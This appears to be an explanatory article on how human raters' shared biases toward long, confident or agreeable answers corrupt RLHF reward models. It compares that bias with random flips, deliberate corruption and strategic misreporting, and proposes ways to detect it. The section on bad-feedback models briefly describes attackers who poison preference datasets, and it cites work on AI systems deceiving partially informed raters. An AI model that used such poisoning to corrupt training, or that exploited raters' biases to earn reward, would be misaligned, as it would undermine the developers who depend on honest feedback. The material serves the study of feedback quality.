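# Systematic Human Rating Errors: Why They Differ from Noise, Sabotage and Strategic Misreporting

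## How human ratings train a model, and what counts as a rating error

A systematic rating error is a wrong judgment that people make sincerely, and in the same direction, when they compare answers from an AI system. Companies that build language models (programs such as ChatGPT or Claude, which produce text in reply to a prompt) pay people, called raters, to read pairs of answers and pick the better one. They then train the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters picked. Raters tend to favor answers that are long, confident, fluent or in agreement with the user. When a rater picks such an answer and it is wrong, that choice trains the model to produce more answers like it. These raters choose honestly and click the button they meant to click, and since most of them lean the same way, hiring more of them mostly yields more of the same choices.

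Research on bad feedback has mostly dealt with randomly flipped labels, labels from saboteurs, and labels that people falsify for gain. Fixes for those problems can leave mistakes uncorrected when raters make them sincerely and in common. Understanding why requires knowing how training uses a rater's choice and being precise about what counts as an error.

### From one choice to a changed model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator that reflects the biases of its data. Post-training turns the document generator into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, raters rank answers.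 Second, the developer combines their rankings if several people judged the same answers. Third, a separate model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose a user asks whether a fair coin is more likely to land heads after five tails in a row, and the language model produces two answers. Answer A says in one sentence that it isn't, because the tosses are independent and the chance is still one half. Answer B discusses the law of averages in three polished paragraphs and concludes that heads is now "due". A rater reads both and picks B.

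Very little of that judgment is used in training. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, raters in Anthropic's early work could mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they favored one answer, but the developers still reduced the mark to a plain choice before training the reward model. The resulting preference pair contains the prompt, the two answers, and a label for B, but not the rater's reasons. The label is purely relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that a model can learn something useful even from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Developers accept these limits because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

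To turn many such choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have used to rank sports teams. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% with a difference of 1 point, 88% with 2, and 95% with 3. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

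The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns r. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the labels in the data. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label. If the network scores A one point above B, the formula gives the rater's choice of B a probability of 27%, and the penalty is 1.31. If B scored one point above A, the penalty would be 0.31. Training therefore raises the score of B, the wrong answer, and lowers the score of A, the right one.

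A click of this kind can affect the scores of other answers, because the network can't keep a separate score for each one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 matches per model on average. In reward modeling, a given answer usually appears in a single comparison, so the network has to derive its score from features that recur across many answers. This lets the network score answers that no rater has seen, but it also lets raters' habits influence those scores. If raters pick the longer answer in thousands of unrelated pairs, length helps to predict their labels, and the network will tend to score long answers higher on every topic.

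In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It divides an answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under a frozen earlier copy, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. The result is used as the answer's score in the same Bradley–Terry formula. Training on the coin pair then directly raises B's probability relative to A's. Neither method includes a check on whether heads really is due.

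### Inconsistency that the formula allows for

If the better answer wins 73% of the time, the worse one gets 27% of the choices, which is normal under the Bradley–Terry formula. With a score difference of 0.2, the weaker answer gets 45%. The frequency of these "wrong" labels shows how close the two answers are. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater who picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts. They call this a weak preference and say that training on it can be defensible. It corresponds to a Bradley–Terry difference of about 1.1. Switching every minority label to the majority side would destroy the information about closeness, because the best-fitting difference has no upper limit when labels are unanimous.

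So an occasional odd choice between close answers is not a defect, but the source of the oddness matters a good deal. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each answer has a fixed value, and that each rater adds a personal bias to each value and picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows exactly if the differences between these biases are independent random draws from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. It also follows if the randomness comes from somewhere else, so we can't tell from a good fit which explanation is true.

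The independence assumption needs scrutiny. It means that one rater's lean toward answer B carries no information about the next rater's. Personal quirks may well be roughly independent, in which case they become the ordinary scatter in the formula, but a lean that most raters share is not independent. An answer's true quality is its quality by the intended standard. Its perceived quality, the quality it seems to have, is its true quality plus any shared bias, meaning the part that depends on features such as length or tone and is common to most raters. Raters choose by perceived quality, so the reward model estimates perceived quality, and may do so very well.

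Ghafouri and colleagues argue that models of this type don't separate weak preferences from variation that follows presentation order or surface wording, which a language model should not learn. The models also don't separate weak preferences from what survey researchers call non-attitudes, the answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. In two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These figures show that the verdict depends heavily on which raters are included, but they don't show that the remaining raters were right, because harmfulness has no answer key.

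### Taste and error

A rating is right or wrong only against some standard, which the developer has to state. Liking long answers is not a mistake in itself, since a rater is right to pick the longer answer for a student who needs to see a derivation. In the coin example, choosing B is an error if the standard is correctness, but not if it is how pleasant the answer is to read. A third standard is the user's later benefit. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan may enjoy the praise today but wish next year that it had warned them.

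Developers have differed on what the standard is and who sets it. Coyne sorts their practice by the role that raters play. In some projects, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model ("we are aligning to our preferences"), and selected raters by their agreement with its own researchers, with 75% as a soft cutoff. In other projects, raters supply independent evidence. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work here because the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" and did not filter them by agreement. In a few proposals, raters have authority, like a small legislature, and their choice counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is evidence of anything else.

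These roles reflect a disagreement about whether raters' choices define quality or only measure it. If they define it, a panel of raters can be unrepresentative or have its choices recorded incorrectly, but it can't be mistaken. This view is plausible for a poem or the tone of a condolence letter, where it is hard to name a standard beyond what people like. Coyne adds that a representative group can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. The view also guards against developers dismissing inconvenient public tastes as bias.

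The view that a rater's choice settles which answer is better fits the coin example badly. A rater who picked B and then works through the arithmetic will usually want to take the choice back, but on this view the first choice couldn't have been a mistake. A defender could reply that the second, informed choice is the one that should count. But a defender who says this already accepts that a sincere choice can fall short of a standard, which is most of what someone needs to argue for the measurement view.

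The measurement view does not specify what the ratings measure. Coyne distinguishes ratings that give evidence about a fact from ratings that give evidence about what a community believes or prefers. The same ratings can be accurate for one purpose and faulty for the other. Suppose almost everyone prefers long answers. Ratings that reflect this preference are accurate if a company wants to know what the public likes, but biased if it wants to know which answers are true.

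Instructions to raters often leave unclear which standard to apply. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could hardly tell from this whether to apply company policy, a personal sense of those words or the community's. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" alone can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Coyne advises splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and treating each on its own terms. People with the relevant expertise could then rate correctness, and a representative panel could rate tone. This also seems sensible for identifying rating errors, since the developer would have to say which ratings have a right answer.

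The idea of a systematic rating error depends on the measurement view, in which ratings are judged against a standard such as correctness or later benefit. The same is true of any claim that raters favored a worse answer, that a correction made ratings more accurate, or that gold labels (labels from a source trusted to be right, such as an expert with an answer key) exposed a fault. Claims about what influences raters don't depend on this view. For example, whether an extra paragraph raises an answer's chance of winning is a question of cause and effect. If choices define quality, a sincere mistake shared by raters no longer counts as an error, but slips, sabotage and lies told for money are still bad feedback because they put labels in the data that differ from an honest choice.

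### Where human ratings are still in use

Post-training once centered on human comparisons. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how this changed. InstructGPT used a single pipeline in 2022. Open recipes in 2024 put DPO before reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of post-training. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and merge them into one.

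Much of the newer training signal comes from sources other than human ratings. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge scores an answer on each criterion and combines the scores into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. AI models also replace human raters outright, which relieves the bottleneck of human labeling, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model rates answers against written principles. Coyne reports that in early studies AI ratings did about as well as human ones on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost, though this doesn't show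 whether AI raters share human biases.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* finds that most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google (2026) lists human-preference data in its July summary of what went into Gemini's post-training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing an Anthropic risk report, says that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Those exchanges include open-ended conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke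 bad behavior, so the number of ratings is probably much smaller.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much weight human ratings carry in any current model. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no developer has released an open model together with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

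## Four models of bad feedback applied to one pair of answers

Take the coin question again, with one detail changed. Answer A is still a single correct sentence, but it now opens with "I think". Answer B is still three confident paragraphs that end in the wrong conclusion. The standard is correctness, and A's true advantage is 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, so raters who judged by true quality alone would choose A 73% of the time. Suppose that a great many people rate this pair. (Real datasets often hold a single label per pair, and the percentages below then describe a large group of similar pairs.)

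Researchers have a formula for each of the four ways these votes can go wrong. Below, d is A's true advantage, σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry formula 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), and p is σ(1), or 73%.

### What each model does to the vote

Random flips are accidents. A finger slips, or a script swaps two columns, and the label comes out reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard version, in which every label has the same probability ε of reversing, whatever the answers contain:

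P(label favors A) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

A gets 68.5% of the recorded votes when ε is 10%, and 55% when ε is 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues require ε to be below 50%, so the better answer always keeps its majority. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses the same definition and has a separate category for pairs on which raters are unsure. A flip is therefore an accident, in addition to the ordinary hesitation between two close answers.

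Hostile labels come from someone who wants to damage the trained model. If an attacker controls a fraction ε of the raters, and a fraction h of the attacker's labels go to A, then

P(label favors A) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × h

The attacker can set h to any value, and zero is the worst for A. Even then, with 5% hostile raters, A gets 69.5%. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) covers a stronger attacker, who reads the finished dataset and then changes up to a fraction ε of its entries, including the answers themselves. If this attacker changed 5% of the votes on this pair, all of them votes for A, A would fall only to 68.1%. But the limit applies to the whole dataset, so an attacker who can change 5% of a large dataset could change every vote on this pair.

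A strategic misreport comes from a rater who has a real opinion and reports a different one to get something. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who want to pull the trained model toward their own tastes. A truthful rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the rater's own scores. A strategic rater's labels follow the same formula with invented scores:

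P(label favors A) = σ(m), where m is the invented difference between A and B

A rater who wants the chatbot to write at length might act as if B were ten points better, and so vote for B every time. If a bloc of raters does this and everyone else is honest, B wins the majority only when the bloc exceeds about 32% of all raters. Far fewer people can spoil the trained model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing training method, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that is irrelevant to what anyone wants, so no one else's votes counteract it.

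With a shared bias, nobody slips and nobody lies. Raters choose by perceived quality, which is true quality plus the shared bias, and they report that choice truthfully. If b is the bias toward B, then

P(label favors A) = σ(d − b)

Let b be 1.62, chosen to give round numbers. B now seems better by 0.62 points, and A gets 35% of the votes. The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists both parts of this bias in its table of common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent wrong answers.

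The majority reverses when b passes 1, A's true advantage. A smaller bias also does harm, but it is harder to see because A still wins. With b at 0.5, A keeps 62% of the votes, yet a reward model trained on them will put A ahead by half a point instead of a full point.

B can win the majority even if some raters don't share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models a mixture in which a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose chance of picking an answer has shifted by δ, so the average shifts by f × δ. Here δ is 38 percentage points, the drop from 73% to 35% in the chance of picking A, so B wins the majority once about 61% of raters have the bias. That is nearly twice the size of the strategic bloc, because biased raters still notice A's merits and vote for it about a third of the time.

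The models differ in whether the error depends on what the answers contain, whether raters share it, and whether raters report what they believe.

| Model | Depends on content? | Shared across raters? | Report matches belief? | A's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | No | No | No, by accident | 68.5% with 10% flips |
| Hostile labels | If the attacker wants it to | Only among attackers | No | At least 69.5% with 5% hostile raters |
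| Strategic misreports | Yes, as suits the rater | Only among raters with the same interest | No, on purpose | Below 50% once a bloc exceeds 32% |
| Shared bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | 35% with a bias of 1.62 |

The last question is about the rater's own view, which may be wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues also define truthful reporting by comparing the labels with the rater's own preferences, so every rater who sincerely prefers B counts as truthful.

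### What more raters do

The usual advice for unreliable votes is to collect more of them. The mathematical basis is a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns majority votes between two options. It assumes that voters are competent, meaning each is right more than half the time, and independent, meaning one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that jury theorems presuppose an objectively correct option, so the theorems apply to ratings only if there is a standard that raters can get wrong.

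Fifteen independent raters who are each right 65% of the time produce a correct majority about 89% of the time. With 10% random flips, each recorded vote on the coin pair is right 68.5% of the time. The majority of fifteen such votes is right about 93% of the time, so collecting more votes is a good remedy for flips.

Under the shared bias, each vote is right 35% of the time, so adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority vote of fifteen raters is right only about 11% of the time, and that of 101 raters is right roughly one time in a thousand.

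A reward model has a similar problem. A statistician would estimate A's advantage at −0.62 from 100 votes split 35 to 65, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.03 to −0.21. With 10,000 votes split in the same proportion, the interval would narrow to about −0.66 to −0.58. The true value is +1, so the extra votes make the estimate much more precise but no more accurate.

The majority goes wrong because each rater has only a 35% chance of being right. Correlation between raters plays no part, because the calculation above assumes that each rater decides independently once the two answers are on the screen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat these two problems separately. In their mixture, correlation does not change the average shift f × δ, but it reduces how much information each extra rater adds. In their illustration, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1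 inside each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. They add that nobody has directly measured that correlation among people who rate AI answers, so the 0.1 is a guess.

A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) covers both problems. S stands for everything the voters have in common, and p(S) is each voter's chance of being right given S. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Treating votes as independent once S is fixed is an older idea, which *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits to a 1993 paper by Ladha.

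In a set of ratings, S includes the pair of answers itself. So if the bias outweighs the true advantage on a fifth of the pairs, majority labels from an unlimited crowd will be wrong on that fifth. On the rest, where the bias only narrows the gap, a large enough crowd will still pick the right answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar floor on error for panels of AI agents whose judgments have a common component. Replacing the human crowd with AI judges therefore helps only if the judges don't lean the same way.

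### Whether shared bias is a separate model

A statistician might reply that shared bias is just noise whose rate depends on the pair. Few researchers still think every label is equally likely to be wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes content-dependent noise as typical of preference data, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. If each pair can have its own flip rate, a rate of 82.5% on the coin pair turns 73% into 35%, as the shared bias does.

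The arithmetic is correct, but the theorems about content-dependent noise exclude a flip rate of 82.5%. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove that a method which learns to predict noisy labels as well as possible will also, with enough data, predict the clean ones as well as possible. The flip rate can vary in any way from case to case, provided that it stays below one half everywhere. The right label is then the more common one in every case, so the best guess about the noisy label is also the best guess about the true one, whereas at 82.5% the best guess about the noisy label is the wrong answer.

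Their error bound shows the same limit. It multiplies the method's excess error on noisy labels by 1 / (1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the highest flip rate in the data. The multiplier is 5 at a rate of 40% and 50 at 49%. At 50% it is infinite, and at 82.5% it is negative, which makes no sense for a bound on error.

The critic could instead let the flip rate depend on the label as well as the pair. Turning 52% of the votes for A into votes for B, and leaving the votes for B alone, also gives 35%. This meets the basic condition that Menon and colleagues set for such noise, that the two flip rates add up to less than 100%. But they no longer prove that the best guess survives, only that the noisy labels keep cases in the right order, from the clearest win to the clearest loss. Even that requires further conditions, roughly that mistakes are most common where the true probabilities are close to even.

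A bias toward length need not follow that pattern. Consider a second pair, in which the answers are equally long and one has a true advantage of 0.2. Raters who judged only by true quality would prefer the better answer 73% of the time in the coin pair and 55% of the time in the second pair. Length bias lowers the first figure to 35% and leaves the second at 55%, which reverses their order.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, go further and allow flip rates above one half. Their method alternates between training a language model and training a small model of the flips. When the flip model assigns a high probability that a label is reversed, training can push toward the answer the rater rejected. They tested the method on labels they had flipped themselves, using a rule based on length and other features of the two answers. With 40% of labels flipped in one dataset,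 it predicted clean preferences with 71% accuracy, against 52% for ordinary DPO. The method seems to directly address the coin pair.

A shared bias toward long, confident answers differs from a flip as Xu and colleagues define it. They assume that the rater first forms a correct preference and that something external, such as a distraction or tampering, then reverses it. They also base the flip rate on features that stay the same when the two answers trade places, such as the size of the gap in length, so the rate can't depend on which answer is longer. Suppose that on another question the long, confident answer is the correct one, again by 1 point. With a shared bias of 1.62 in its favor, it would get 93% of the votes. With a flip rate of 82.5% for every pair with a large gap in length, it would get 35%. A method that reversed the labels on such pairs would therefore turn a correct verdict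 into a wrong one.

Xu and colleagues also prove that their flip model converges quickly to the right values, but the proof assumes that the language model already predicts clean preferences accurately. In practice, they first fit the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training, then alternate between updating the two. They rely on early training because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels. But a liking for long answers is a general pattern too, so the language model would presumably learn it early, as part of what people want.

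Under any noise model, the same ratings can fit different combinations of true advantage and bias. A 35% share for A fits a true advantage of 1 with a bias of 1.62 toward B as well as it fits a true advantage of −0.62 with no bias. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a general result of this kind. Without further assumptions, nobody can learn from people's choices alone both what they value and how they turn those values into choices. The paper is about raters who see only part of what an AI system did. They may miss an error because they can't see it, or because they don't fully understand what they see. The rater who finds the law of averages convincing is in much the same position.

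An existing model can also account for shared bias by treating it as corruption. Mandal and colleagues let an attacker make any change, including one that produces the biased labels. Moving A from 73% to 35% means changing 38 of every 100 votes. If a fifth of the pairs are like this one, the imaginary attacker has altered nearly 8% of the dataset. The model's guarantees still hold, but the loss they permit grows with the altered share and doesn't vanish as more data comes in, so they may be very weak at this level of corruption. They also have to hold against the worst possible attacker. Shared bias is more regular because it follows length and tone, so a developer who knows its size can do better than one who prepares for every possible attack.

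Strategic misreporting can reproduce the votes too. With the invented difference m set to −0.62, the formula gives 35%. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a more desirable model by reporting falsely. That guarantee can hold for biased raters, who have no reason to lie, but the method still learns from their honest preference for B.

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a more general version of the objection, that a Bradley–Terry model with extra parameters for each rater and item could absorb whatever structure the errors have. They agree that such extensions exist, but reply that different failures need different treatment. In their view, a developer should discount a rater who has no opinion but fix a question that people misread, and can't tell these failures apart from a single noise term.

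A parameter for each rater captures how that rater differs from the others, so it misses a preference for longer answers that all the raters share. A parameter for length would pick up that preference, but length sometimes does make an answer better, and the ratings don't show how much of the effect is deserved.

The critic is right that, with enough gold labels, the difference between the models becomes partly a matter of vocabulary. Someone who knows that A is correct can describe the coin pair by a flip rate of 82.5% or by a bias of 1.62, and both descriptions fit. *CleanRM* (2026), which treats noise as specific to each pair, relies on a small set of clean labels alongside the noisy ones. Those clean labels come from outside the ratings, so a developer who has only ratings lacks them.

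Errors that depend on content can also do less damage than random ones at the same rate, so a developer can't predict the harm from the error rate alone. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a small vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, in place of a human rater to train an agent on a control task. The model's preferences were wrong 46% of the time, and the agent still learned. With random flips at the same rate, learning failed completely. One possible explanation is that the model erred mostly on pairs where the choice mattered little.

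### Fatigue, shortcuts and differences in values

Real raters don't always fit one row of the table. A tired rater might click without reading. If 20% of raters do this and pick at random, A gets 68.5% of the votes, the same share as when 10% of votes are flipped at random. A tired rater might also skim, which favors whichever answer looks more thorough. If the 20% all pick B as a result, A's share drops to 58%. Fatigue causes both errors, but only the second depends on the answers' content and consistently favors one kind of answer.

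Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that the strain of spending long periods on distressing material may lead people to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Random shifts in both directions would average out, but if many raters shifted in the same direction for months, the result would be a shared bias. In one of their illustrations, shifting a fifth of the labels by 15 percentage points moves an even split to 53% and changes the difference in learned scores by 0.12. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and there is little on people who compare AI answers.

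Some raters have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in one dataset in which a rater had given clearly different scores to identical material, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive. Labels from people with no opinion behave like random flips if nothing influences them. If length or position on the screen pushes most of these raters the same way, their labels behave like shared bias, even though they don't reflect a sincere belief.

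Shortcuts are harder to classify because the same click can be honest or dishonest. One rater picks the longer answer after concluding from experience that longer answers are usually better. That belief may be mistaken, but the rater reports it honestly. Another rater picks the longer answer without forming a view, because checking the probability would take five minutes and the pay is per item. This is a strategic misreport, since the rater presents a guess as a judgment for money. The two choices look identical in the data, but the raters should respond differently to incentives. Better pay for careful work gives the second rater a reason to check, but may not change the first rater's opinion.

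Disagreement about values may involve no error at all. *CleanRM* gives the example of two replies to someone in difficulty, one more practical and the other more empathetic. Raters who care most about emotional support may choose the empathetic reply, and *CleanRM* counts their votes as departures from a true preference for the practical one. That is fair only if someone has decided beforehand that practical help is the standard. Otherwise, a 60–40 split accurately measures a divided public, and adding raters will make the measurement more accurate. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, makes the related point that a single feedback function may be unable to represent people who contradict one another.

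The two kinds of disagreement can occur on the same pair. Some people who choose B in the coin example believe that heads is due. Others may know that it isn't and choose B anyway because they enjoyed reading it. Telling everyone the correct answer would separate the two groups, because only the first would want to change their vote.

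## Testing which kind of error a set of ratings contains

A developer who suspects that something is wrong with a set of preference pairs can use four tests to narrow down the cause. They can collect second labels for some pairs, compare a sample with gold labels, edit answers to change their length or tone but not their content, and change what raters gain from their choices. The first two tests don't change the rating task. The last is the most disruptive, and is worth running only if the others suggest a bias that might be deliberate.

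| Model | Repeat labels | Gold-labeled sample | Same content, more length | Labels that no longer count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Raters contradict themselves | Errors fall evenly | No change | No change |
| Hostile labels | A few raters agree with one another against the rest | Errors come from a few raters | Votes change only if length is the target | Errors fall if the attacker believes it |
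| Strategic misreports | Raters with the same interest agree | Errors serve that interest | Votes change only if length is the interest | Errors fall |
| Shared bias | Raters can agree with themselves and one another | Errors pile up where the longer answer is wrong | The longer version wins more often with most raters | No change |

### Repeat labels

The simplest test is to show raters some pairs twice and have other raters label the same pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 job. The two answers should also switch sides in the repeat, so that a rater who always clicks on the left picks a different answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026)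 used this design with people who rated how similar two answers were. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale.

If raters had settled opinions and contradicted themselves only by accident, we could estimate their flip rate, ε, by having them repeat comparisons. A rater's two labels agree when the rater slips on neither or on both, so the agreement rate would be (1 − ε)² + ε². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which would mean a flip rate of 20%. But accidental slips probably don't explain all the disagreement. Agreement was 59% where the first preference had been slight and 74% elsewhere, as one would expect if people were hesitating between close answers. With so few comparisons, that difference could also be due to chance.

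Agreement between raters measures how lopsided their votes are, but not whether the majority is right. If a fraction p of raters choose A, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is the same if p and 1 − p are swapped. On the biased coin pair, where 35% of raters choose A, two raters agree about 55% of the time, the same as if 65% chose A. If a stronger bias gave the wrong answer 95% of the votes, raters would agree about 90% of the time, and a developer could easily mistake that for high quality.

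Few public datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. Only the 44 PRISM cases described earlier were exact repeats, so some of the other differences may be reasonable reactions to different answers.

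Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result, that majority harm labels changed for 18.6% of prompts after they removed inconsistent raters, comes from a different measure. For each PluriHarms rater, they calculated how much the scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave higher harm scores. They then simulated five-rater panels. They report in their appendix that majority labels changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

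These numbers are weaker evidence of a directional bias than they may seem. Prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who notices those differences can also get a high inconsistency score. A rater who clicks at random averages about 50 on a 100-point scale, so if most prompts deserve more than that, random clicking alone would make inconsistent raters look lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each half with the full pool, but not with randomly chosen halves. That comparison would have shown how many labels change just because the panel changes.

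Consistency checks can't detect the error of a rater who misreads the criterion the same way every time or always overvalues length.

### A gold-labeled sample

The developer needs a source outside the ratings to find out which side of a vote is right. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured its regular raters' accuracy against labels that a separate team with more expertise and training gave to a random 210 items. But a single accuracy figure can hide a shared bias, so the developer should also sort the errors by whether the correct answer has more or less of some feature.

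Suppose the developer checks 200 pairs and sorts them by length:

| | Correct answer is longer | Correct answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs checked | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that raters made | 10 | 40 |
| Errors expected from uniform flips | 25 | 25 |

Raters made 50 errors in all, a rate of 25%. If flips were uniform, the standard error of the difference between the two columns would be √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or 6.1 percentage points. The actual difference is 30 points, nearly five standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in a million tries. The flip model of Xu and colleagues, in which the flip rate depends on the size of the length gap but not its direction, also predicts equal error rates in the two columns if the length gaps are similar in size.

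The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the bias from these counts. Raters chose correctly 90% of the time in the first column and 60% in the second, which correspond to score differences of 2.20 and 0.41. If the typical true advantage is the same in both columns, it is the midpoint, 1.30, and the length bias is 0.90. Without the bias, raters would have made about 21 errors in each column, or 43 in total. The bias adds only seven errors overall because it also helps raters when the longer answer is right. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see 75% instead of 79% and might not suspect a bias.

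A minority of raters could produce the same table. If 30% always picked the longer answer and everyone else erred on 14% of pairs regardless of length, the table would again show 10 and 40 errors. Counting each rater's errors would distinguish the two cases. On 20 pairs whose correct answer is shorter, a rater who always picks the longer one gets all 20 wrong, while a typical rater with the shared bias gets about 8 wrong. The developer should also choose which features to test in advance. Testing ten unrelated features at the usual 5% level gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap when none exists.

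Gold labels can be wrong too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared ordinary crowdworkers with screened experts on the same items and found that the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of items in one dataset and 8.5% in another. Both groups still ranked the AI models in the same order, so the disagreement would not have shown on a leaderboard.

Random mistakes in the gold labels do little harm to this test. If they affected 9% of the 200 pairs, the apparent error rates would rise to 14.5% and 44.5%, and the 30-point gap would remain. Experts who also like long answers are a bigger problem. If they marked the longer answer as correct on 20 of the 100 pairs where the shorter one was right, the gap would shrink to about 22 points, and it would shrink further if experts and raters tended to be misled by the same answers. Where one exists, an answer key or a program that checks the result is therefore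 better than an expert's judgment.

### Edits that leave the content alone

The gold sample shows that errors correlate with answer length, but length may not be the cause. Pairs with a short correct answer might be harder to judge, for example because a mistake is easier to miss in a long answer. Long answers might also sound more confident. To isolate length, the developer can write a second version of an answer that is longer but adds no information, and show each version to a random half of the raters alongside the same competing answer. Any difference between the two groups' votes beyond chance then comes from the edit.

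In the coin example, the developer could cut answer B to one confident sentence that still calls heads "due". If the errors were random flips, A's share would stay the same. If length accounted for 1 point of the 1.62-point bias, A's share would rise from 35% to 59%. About 65 votes per version would detect a change of that size four times out of five. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% equally reliably would take nearly 1,600 votes per version.

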